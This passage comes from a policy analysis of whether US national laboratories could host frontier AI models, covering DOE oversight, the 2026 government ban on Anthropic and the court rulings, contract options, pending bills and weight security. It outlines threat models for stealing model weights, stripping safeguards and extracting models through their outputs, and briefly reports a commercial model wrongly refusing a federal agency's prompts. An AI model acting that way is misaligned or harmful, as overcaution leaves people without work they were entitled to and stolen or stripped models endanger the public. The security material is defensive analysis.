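Los Alamos does much less work for outside customers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* estimates that customers such as the Department of Defense, the FBI and the CIA pay for $225 million of work a year, or between 3% and 4% of the laboratory's budget. Nuclear Watch campaigns against weapons work at the laboratory and based its estimate on past years. Argonne also takes outside work, so defense probably makes up a somewhat larger share of its total work than DOE's tables suggest.

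These arrangements matter for AI because a laboratory's outside customers could benefit from its model. If an intelligence agency hires Sandia to study foreign computer networks, and Sandia's staff use a frontier model for the work, the agency gets the results without having its own copy of the model. The developer's license and DOE's rules determine whether this is allowed.

DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is also one of the 18 members of the intelligence community. It draws on laboratory scientists to assess foreign nuclear programs and tries to protect the laboratories from spies. The office reports to the secretary of energy, while the director of national intelligence coordinates the community and shapes its budget. An intelligence agency could therefore obtain an early model sent to DOE without the model leaving the department.

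### Who gives the orders

The president appoints the secretary of energy and the NNSA's administrator with the Senate's consent and can dismiss either at any time. The AEC's members had more legal protection, because they served fixed terms and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Truman still overruled Dean on custody, because the act let him. A secretary of energy who wanted to refuse such an order today would have less protection than Dean did, and in 2026 DOE obeyed the president's order against Anthropic.

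The Pentagon also has a formal role in the work of the weapons laboratories through the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body chaired by a senior defense official. The council sets priorities for the stockpile and reviews the NNSA's budget, but it has no such role at Argonne.

The contractor that manages a laboratory decides who gets an account on its computers and can investigate misuse, but it can do little to block an order from the Department of Energy, which sets its fee. A university running a laboratory could protest if it objected to how the government was using a model, or it could decline to bid when its contract ended. If it didn't bid, another contractor would take over the same buildings and computers and most of the same staff.

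Laboratory directors have more independence when they report on the condition of nuclear warheads. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must write to the secretaries of energy and defense on this subject, and the secretaries must pass the letters to the president unchanged. The law protects the directors' technical judgment even when it is unwelcome. A similar letter about the AI models that a laboratory hosts could warn of dangerous abilities, though it wouldn't give the directors any power over how the government used the models.

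### What can the overseers see?

DOE's inspector general can audit any part of the department, including the NNSA and its contractors, and can demand documents. The secretary of defense may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit that touches on intelligence or sensitive military plans, but the law gives the secretary of energy no equivalent power. However, the president can remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including DOE's.

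The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and is outside the president's control. It has criticized DOE's management of contractors for decades, and some of its auditors hold the clearances needed for nuclear weapons work. The GAO could examine whether a laboratory keeps proper records of who uses a model, but it can't order the laboratory to change anything. It has also often struggled to get information about intelligence programs.

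Congress controls the laboratories' money, but it divides oversight among many committees. The AEC dealt with a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the law required it to keep "fully and currently informed". Congress abolished that committee in 1977. The armed services committees now oversee the NNSA, other committees oversee science and energy research, and the intelligence committees oversee DOE's intelligence office. Each committee therefore sees only part of what a platform like Genesis does, because the platform serves all three kinds of work.

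Even the Joint Committee was not fully informed. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon reported only matters it considered significant, and only after reaching a final decision. The Pentagon never officially told the committee about a "two-key" arrangement for sharing custody of some thermonuclear warheads with an ally.

Classification makes each of these checks harder. Information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, under rules dating from the 1946 act. If a scientist at Los Alamos asks a model about a warhead and the model gives a useful answer, both the question and the answer may be secret before any official has looked at them. An overseer needs the right clearance, a reason to see the records and usually a secure room to read them in. Members of Congress don't need a clearance, but most of their staff do,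 and members can ask about a program only if they know it exists.

Journalists, outside scientists and courts therefore have little evidence to examine. If officials used a model on a classified machine to spy on political opponents, the evidence would be in logs that only people with security clearances could read, and most of them work for the executive branch or its contractors. An employee could report the abuse to the inspector general or an intelligence committee, but would risk prosecution for taking it to the press.

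### Argonne or Los Alamos?

Argonne and Oak Ridge do open research and host outside users, which makes them much more civilian than Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. If Argonne or Oak Ridge hosted a frontier model for open research, university users would learn what it could do and could tell the public. Misuse would be harder to hide, since many of the people nearby would not be obliged to keep the work secret.

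Los Alamos would be the better host for tests that involve weapons secrets because it has cleared staff and an isolated network. But a model there would add to the capabilities of a nuclear weapons program under the president's control. Although the company would lose its monopoly, the public would learn very little about the model, which is a poor result if the aim is to spread knowledge and power more widely.

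A science laboratory is therefore a better main host for a counterweight to company insiders, while the weapons laboratories should do the tests that only they can do. This arrangement wouldn't securely separate the model from the military. Argonne and Los Alamos answer to the same secretary, and unless a license or a new law prevented it, the president could order a copy of Argonne's model sent to the Pentagon as easily as Truman sent the bomb cores to Guam.

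## Did civilian status protect the laboratories' access when the government broke with Anthropic?

Civilian status did not protect the laboratories' access at first. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over the company's terms for military customers. By the next working day, the NNSA was halting work that used those products. A federal judge blocked the ban a month later, and in August she ruled that DOE had broken the law by carrying it out.

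The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026, is the fullest public account of these events. It relies mostly on facts neither side disputed.

### What the Pentagon wanted and what Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic allowed military users to do some things that its ordinary terms restrict, such as offensive hacking. But it always prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

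In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

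Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies too, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

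Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The president announced the ban the next afternoon on social media. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Taken literally, Hegseth's declaration also applied to some of the contractors that manage the laboratories. Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia, is a large defense contractor, so it would have had to choose between Anthropic and its military business. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

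### What DOE did

Claude was available at at least two DOE laboratories when the ban came. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Berkeley Lab and Livermore, where nearly all staff could use it.

On Monday 2 March, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used an Anthropic model, and it sent stop-work orders to Anthropic. The orders may have affected their joint project on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions, but Judge Lin's ruling doesn't specify the contracts. Because the instruction to teams applied to any such work the NNSA funded, it would have covered a weapons project at Livermore, even though the scientists there work for a contractor.

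The rest of the department also complied. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the president had directed (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). There is no public sign that DOE asked to exempt scientific work.

The Pentagon gave itself more time to stop using Claude than many civilian agencies did. The president had allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Salem took the phase-out to cover all agencies, but many civilian agencies didn't use it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the rest of the government, removed Claude from its shared AI service the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately,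 and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude until late summer, while agencies with no part in its dispute with Anthropic lost access within days.

What happened at Livermore is less clear. Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic seems to have announced when staff lost access to Claude, or whether all of them did. The NNSA pays for more than nine-tenths of the work DOE funds there, so pausing the use of Claude on NNSA projects would have stopped most use at the laboratory. But Livermore had an ordinary business subscription and could have paused that use without closing anyone's account.

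DOE had little to cancel in the Genesis partnership because Anthropic had made only tentative offers. Anthropic joined the October round of pledges, so the relationship survived in some form.

### How access returned

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the ban while the case continued. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed on 2 April but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

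On 3 April, 35 days after the president's post, GSA said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its position before the ban. By 6 April, federal workers were hearing that they could log back in to Claude for Government, according to *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026).

Livermore's subscription was a different product, Claude for Enterprise. DOE was a defendant in the case, so the injunction stopped it from enforcing the ban there too. No public account gives a date when Livermore's staff resumed work with Claude. The injunction left each agency free to do anything it could lawfully have done before 27 February, including choosing another supplier, so it didn't require Livermore's staff to resume.

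Five weeks is fast for a lawsuit against a presidential order, but it would be a long time for a laboratory using a model to find software flaws before a company's insiders could exploit them. The timing was also lucky, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its model for finding such flaws, on 7 April, four days after GSA restored access.

### Why the judge ruled against DOE

In August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. She also found that the government had denied the company due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond.

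A federal statute, 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless the law authorizes it. Judge Lin also held that DOE had no legal authority for its orders enforcing the ban, because the ban was unconstitutional. She held the same for the Pentagon and seven other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department.

The government replied that the civilian agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models", but Judge Lin found that they hadn't been comparing products. One after another, the agencies had written that they were carrying out the president's directive, and Anthropic had lost current customers and the chance of future business with them. The government's argument does make some sense for ordinary purchasing, since a laboratory that replaces Claude with a cheaper model isn't punishing anyone,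 and courts could hardly review every such choice.

Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, avoided this holding because the evidence didn't show that they had made a final decision. The holding covered DOE even though the NNSA had also called its action a pause. The court didn't explain the difference, but it was probably the formal stop-work orders.

The decision gives the laboratories only limited protection. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. DOE could, for example, let Livermore's subscription expire because a competitor was better or cheaper.

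Judge Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company hadn't shown that he lacked the authority to give agencies such an order. A president who gave a plausible technical reason, followed the proper procedure and didn't attack the company's politics might therefore be able to remove a model from every laboratory.

The rights at issue in the case also belonged to Anthropic. DOE was a defendant, and no laboratory sued to get Claude back. If Anthropic had decided that fighting the president would hurt its business, probably no one else would have gone to court on Livermore's behalf.

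Thayer (2026) criticizes Judge Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He agrees that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

This concern is reasonable for a commander but a weak justification for a ban at DOE. Anthropic's two restrictions had little to do with fusion research or paperwork at Livermore. Judge Lin noted that the ban covered agencies with no national security role, and that the government had no evidence it needed to be so broad. Civilian status therefore helped in court, although this argument helps DOE less than most civilian agencies because DOE builds nuclear weapons.

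### The Pentagon's win in a second court

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court under each. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, could hear the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
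|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's ban, the agencies' compliance, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under the 2018 act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the ban, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Direct effect on DOE | Its orders were unlawful | None |

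In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After this decision, Anthropic couldn't have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could use Claude only outside their work for the Pentagon.

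The September ruling, decided by two votes to one, depended on whether a supplier must have bad intent to be a "supply chain risk." The 2018 act covers a supplier that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and similar actors. The majority held that to manipulate can mean to operate or control something skillfully, so a supplier's motive doesn't matter.

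Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was targeting deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

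The ruling could affect the laboratories indirectly, because they also work for the Pentagon. A Sandia engineer might be allowed to use Claude on a project for the NNSA but not on one for the Air Force, depending on how the Pentagon treats its agreements with the laboratories. The 2018 act also gives its powers to the head of any executive agency, including the secretary of energy. If the majority's reading stands, the secretary could use the act against a company whose license restricted what the laboratories did with its model.

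Both cases could still change. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the request was pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The government's appeal against the March injunction may also resume now, because the two sides had put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

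### A developer that withdraws and a president who forbids

The lawsuit also produced the best public evidence on whether a developer can interfere with a model after delivery. The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Two Anthropic executives described in sworn statements how the system works. Anthropic supplies a model, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to agree to install it.

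The government had strong reason to contradict this account but offered no evidence against it. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other company's opaque AI model.

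A government host with its own isolated copy of a model is therefore well protected if the developer withdraws. The same should be true of o3 on Venado, although the court heard no evidence about OpenAI's models. The host would still not receive later versions.

Livermore's subscription offers no such protection. The ruling describes how Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from another civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 2025. Nobody found any malice, but the agency couldn't solve the problem alone, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix it.

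The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June affected far more users. Anthropic said it could comply with the export controls only by cutting everyone off, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. A laboratory with its own copy of the weights might have been able to block only its foreign staff.

Having the weights on site would not have protected a laboratory's access from a presidential ban. If the president had banned OpenAI's models in February, o3 would have remained usable on Venado, but the administrators, who work for a contractor that DOE pays and evaluates, would have had to stop people from using it. Having the weights would mainly have helped after the injunction, when the laboratory could have restarted the model without waiting for OpenAI.

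Anthropic wanted to keep its government customers, but the White House made them leave. Hosting would have protected the laboratories if Anthropic had tried to withdraw its models, but not from a White House decision to stop using them.

### Did the laboratories do better than the Pentagon?

Civilian status did protect the laboratories' access on paper. After the September ruling, DOE could still buy and use Claude, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force. The legal system arguably worked, because a judge restored civilian access within weeks and later held that the agencies had acted unlawfully.

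In practice, an agency's legal position didn't determine which models it could use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April. The NSA did so despite the Pentagon's own designation, but no laboratory is known to have had the model. The administration was evidently willing to make exceptions for models it wanted badly enough.

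The five-week gap in access matters more than the eventual victory if the laboratories are to be a counterweight to company insiders. Throughout the ban, Anthropic's staff could use its newest models and the public could use the released ones, but a scientist on an NNSA project was not supposed to use either. The president's attempt to punish the company therefore widened its insiders' advantage over the government's own scientists during those weeks.

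## What would make the laboratories' access binding?

A laboratory can lose a model because the developer stops supplying it or because the administration stops the laboratory from using it. A good contract can deal with much of the first problem. Only an act of Congress could do much about the second, since the president can usually get an agency to cancel its contracts. None of the main federal proposals of late 2026 would give a laboratory the right to use a company's model, although most would provide for testing it.

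### Six legal routes to a model

A memorandum of understanding records what two organizations hope to do together. It usually doesn't require either side to spend money or hand anything over, and either can withdraw on short written notice or do nothing. Agencies like these documents because they are quick to sign and give later contracts a starting point.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract that lets a federal laboratory and a company work on a shared project. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s. The laboratory may contribute staff and facilities but can't pay the company. The company may contribute money, staff or technology, including an unreleased model. At most DOE laboratories, the managing contractor signs the agreement and DOE approves it. A CRADA normally covers one project and commonly lets either side leave on about 30 days' notice.

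A purchase or license gives the laboratory firmer rights. A developer that sells two years' use of a model must provide it for two years. Federal contracts for commercial products also normally require the supplier to keep performing until a dispute is resolved, which would protect a laboratory that fell out with a developer. A managing contractor that buys in its own name would need to put a similar term in its contract with the developer.

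An ordinary purchase contract gives the laboratories weak protection if the supplier refuses to provide the model. Courts usually award money, such as the extra cost of buying elsewhere, but no other company sells the same frontier model. The government can normally end a contract whenever it likes through "termination for convenience", paying for the work done so far, so the contract binds the company more than it binds the government.

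An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. DOE has had the power to make them for research since 2005. DOE and a company could agree to almost any terms, including access to unreleased models, a long notice period or limits on DOE's right to cancel. This flexibility makes it the best kind of agreement for early access, but the company still has to consent.

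Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept an order that promotes the national defense and fill it before others. Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic in February 2026. Its definition of national defense includes energy production and critical infrastructure, so an order on behalf of a science laboratory is at least conceivable.

A model that a company uses only internally is a harder case. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A company could try to use this exception for a model it had never offered to anyone. Officials might reply that the model was a new version of a product already on sale, or Commerce could direct the company to accept the order anyway. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

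In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the same act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government has therefore used the act to get information about unreleased models, but not to gain use of the models.

Congress could make the laboratories' access binding by requiring developers to supply them with the models they use internally. A president can't take the weights without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no law allowed it. Even under a statute, a developer might be able to demand payment, since the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the government must pay for property it takes.

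| Instrument | Must the company deliver? | Can it cover unreleased models? | Who can end it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | No | Only as a statement of intent | Either side, at once or on short notice |
| CRADA | Yes, what it promised the project | Yes, if the agreement names them | Either side, commonly in about 30 days |
| Purchase or license | Yes, though the usual remedy is money | Yes, but standard subscriptions don't | The government, by notice at any time; the company, when the term ends or as the contract allows |
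| Other transaction | Yes, on the agreed terms | Yes, if the company agrees | Whoever the agreement allows, at the speed it sets |
| Defense Production Act order | Yes, even if it objects | Uncertain for models it has never sold | The executive, the same day; a court, more slowly |
| Statute | Yes | Yes | Congress, usually over months or years |

In principle, a statute would last longest, but Truman's transfer of the bomb cores shows how much a president can do with one vague exception. Officials could also decline to enforce the law against a favored company. To guard against this, Congress would have to give someone outside the administration the right to sue.

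### What did the Genesis partners promise?

The Genesis partnerships are the weakest of the six kinds. The "collaboration agreements" that the Department of Energy announced in December 2025 were memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called them "24 new research partnerships", but the same announcement describes the organizations only as "interested in collaborating". Some had only answered a public request for information, and those with existing DOE projects could have continued them without a memorandum.

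Anthropic called its arrangement with DOE a "multi-year partnership", but the company only "seeks to provide" its model under "potential future arrangements", so it made no binding commitment. If Anthropic had never sent an engineer, DOE would have had no promise to enforce. DOE did not promise to buy anything either.

DOE announced the memorandums without publishing their text, so one of them could contain a firmer commitment. That is unlikely, because a company that had guaranteed access to its unreleased models would have little reason to say it was seeking to provide its released ones.

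OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos under a separate agreement. But nothing in the agreement's published description requires OpenAI to supply another model, let alone one that only OpenAI's own staff can use.

### An illustrative clause

A binding version would have to name a deadline. The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any contract or bill:

> The developer shall give Argonne National Laboratory use of each frontier model, at equal capability, within 30 days of first using it internally. It shall also provide computing power equal to 1% of what its own staff use. The laboratory may use the model for open science, security research and evaluation, and shall keep logs. The developer shall supply updates, and may withdraw the model only if it is dangerous.

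If a developer signed this agreement, almost every term in it would need a definition, and both the developer and the administration could get around a loose one.

"First internal use" is the most important phrase. Developers try out partly trained versions of a model long before it is finished, and a company could delay the first "use" for months by calling all of this "testing". The clause should count time from an event that leaves a record, such as the end of the main training run.

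Anthropic already tracks such a date. It now waits 14 days after training each model before letting the model do research to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If the clause also allowed 14 days from the end of training, Argonne would get the model on the day the model could first help build its successor. Anthropic's staff might still have used it for other things before then.

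Argonne would also need to know that the model existed. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. A laboratory that relied on these reports could learn of a model two months after its own 30-day deadline had passed. The developer should therefore have to notify Argonne directly.

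The term "frontier model" needs a threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets one at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. This is easy to check, but a company could stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, keeping much of the larger model's ability. A test of what the model can do would be harder to avoid but also harder to agree on.

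If the contract promised only "equal capability", a company could deliver a copy that refused more requests, had less time to reason or lacked the tools the company's own staff used. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying capabilities, but their users didn't get the same thing. The contract should require the same weights, tools and settings, and let the laboratory run identical tests on both copies. The administration could also weaken the term through export controls like those of June 2026, which could keep Argonne's foreign scientists from using a model even if the company had made it fully available to the laboratory.

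The requirement sets a share of the company's computing because the company could satisfy a bare duty to provide "use" by running one slow copy of the model. The amount owed would grow with the company, but the company measures its own computing and could leave out its heaviest work by moving it to a subsidiary. An auditor would have to see the total, including subsidiaries. If Argonne ran the model on its own machines instead, DOE could reassign the computing time, as it did with the civilian projects' time on Venado.

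A company might want to limit the permitted uses to "scientific research" and then argue that this excludes searching for software flaws, which is one of the main things a counterweight to insiders has to do. The company might also forbid the laboratory to publish what it learned about the model. An administration would more likely want broader permission. It could insist on "all lawful uses", as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and use Argonne's copy for military or intelligence work. The clause would have to explicitly allow security research and publication, and prohibit transferring the model to other agencies.

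Logs help detect misuse only if the right people can read them. A developer with access to every prompt could see how the laboratory was looking for weaknesses in the developer's own systems. If only DOE officials could read the logs, they could hide their own abuses or classify the logs. One solution is for Argonne to keep the logs and for the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to have a standing right to inspect them.

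The duty to update could fail if the contract borrowed the FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification." The Act defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer that greatly improved a model used only by its own staff would therefore not have to give Argonne the new version. It would be simpler to require the developer to supply whatever version its staff are using, at least once a month.

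The developer's right to withdraw a model is the hardest term to write. A developer should be able to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, especially when some of its own employees doubt that they can control it. But a company in a dispute could call any model dangerous. The clause could require evidence of the danger and leave the decision to a panel that neither side controls. It could also require the laboratory to restrict the model's use until the panel decides.

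DOE can easily end the laboratories' access if the contract includes the usual right to terminate for convenience, which lets it cancel the whole contract by letter. An other transaction agreement could omit that right, but administration officials could still leave the agreement in force and tell Argonne's staff not to use the model, much as the NNSA paused work with Claude. A contract between a developer and Argonne can't prevent this, because DOE directs the laboratory's work.

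### Would the bills of 2026 give the government a model?

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The proposals differ on who examines a model and whether the examiner sees it before the company's own staff use it.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private examiners. Under the July text, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent verification organization licensed by Commerce. The company must give the verifier access to its records, staff and systems, and the verifier reports to Commerce at least every six months. These duties cover internal use as well as released models.

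The secretary of commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. The government would therefore receive reports and could stop a model, but these provisions don't entitle it to a copy of the model.

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would treat delivery of a model to a laboratory as deployment unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. Deployment would require the developer to publish a report on the model, though it could delay publication if the delivery was confidential for security reasons. The bill therefore accommodates companies that choose to share a model confidentially with Argonne or Los Alamos, but it would not require any company to do so.

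LegiScan lists the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lori Trahan, one of its original sponsors, has since revised it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it would leave testing to independent organizations. Because the requirement starts with release, it would do little about models that developers never intend to release.

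The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

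Hashim and colleagues report that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. The government would therefore have a right to test an internal-only model, perhaps before most of the company's staff had used it. But the evaluators would be judging whether the model is safe, and the government would need a separate provision for the right to use it for fusion research or to repair the country's software.

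Dario Amodei's plan has the same limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test every frontier model, and the government could block a company from training one or using it internally. As Stanton reports the plan, the evaluators' "roughly employee-like access" would cover a company's safety practices and risk controls, but it would not include permission to use the model on the public's behalf, which a counterweight would need.

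| Proposal | Right to test | Right to use | Who receives the access or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers assess the company, including its internal use of models | None | Licensed verifiers, who report to Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations, before release | None reported | The verifiers and the new regulator in Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, before internal or external use | None reported | Evaluators under Commerce, with powers for CAISI |
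| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or licensed organizations | None | No single agency named |

A 2025 bill would have assigned mandatory testing to DOE, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but the 2026 proposals all moved the regulator to Commerce. The laboratories could still become users of the models. The SAFE AI Act would need the least change to make their access binding, because evaluators who test a model before internal deployment would know when that deployment began. Congress could require developers to supply the same version to a named science laboratory on the same day. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for suggestions.

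Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

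## Can the laboratories keep a model's weights safe?

Los Alamos got o3 after the public did, so a thief who stole that copy would have had a model that anyone could already pay to use. If a laboratory received each company's internal-only models, those would be far more valuable to a thief. A classified machine at a weapons laboratory probably protects weights at least as well as the companies do. An open scientific machine is riskier, unless the laboratory keeps the weights separate from nearly all of the machine's users. There is no public evidence that either kind of machine could withstand a determined operation by a major foreign power.

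### What a host has to defend against

A foreign state is the most dangerous thief. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst case as the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with up to $1 billion and several years to spend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

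The size of the weight files makes them harder to steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that moving a terabyte of data secretly is hard. A slow connection makes it harder. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could move a terabyte in 80 seconds, but one capped at a megabit a second would need about 93 days. Answers to users' questions are only text, so a laboratory could set a low cap without much inconvenience.

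Staff can also leak a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but two of the best-known leaks came from recipients of a model. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

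An authorized user can do harm without taking the weights, for example by asking the model for help with a cyberattack or by training another model on a large number of its answers. In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of extracting American models on an industrial scale, though it said the copies fell short of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

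The last danger is losing the weights in transit from the company. OpenAI used armed guards and locked briefcases to prevent robbery, but encryption is better protection, because a stolen drive is useless without the key, which travels separately. The laboratory must also check that nobody has altered the files. The developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and send it by another route, and the laboratory can confirm that the delivered files produce the same fingerprint. If a contract promised monthly updates, the developer and the laboratory would have to repeat these steps every month.

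A second copy always adds some risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a company had a 5% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. A laboratory with an independent 1% chance would raise the total to just under 6%, and one with an independent 5% chance would raise it to nearly 10%. However, a thief would get less from the laboratory than from the company. RAND, the research organization, points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across the developer's code, documents and staff, and most of that would never go to Los Alamos.

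### Venado compared with an open machine

Staff need a security clearance and a work-related reason to use a classified machine. Before granting a clearance, the government investigates their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Armed guards protect the site, and the network is not connected to the internet.

| | Classified machine such as Venado | Open machine at a science laboratory |
|---|---|---|
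| Who can log in | Cleared staff, almost all US citizens | Approved scientists from many countries |
| Connection to the internet | None | Yes, for remote users |
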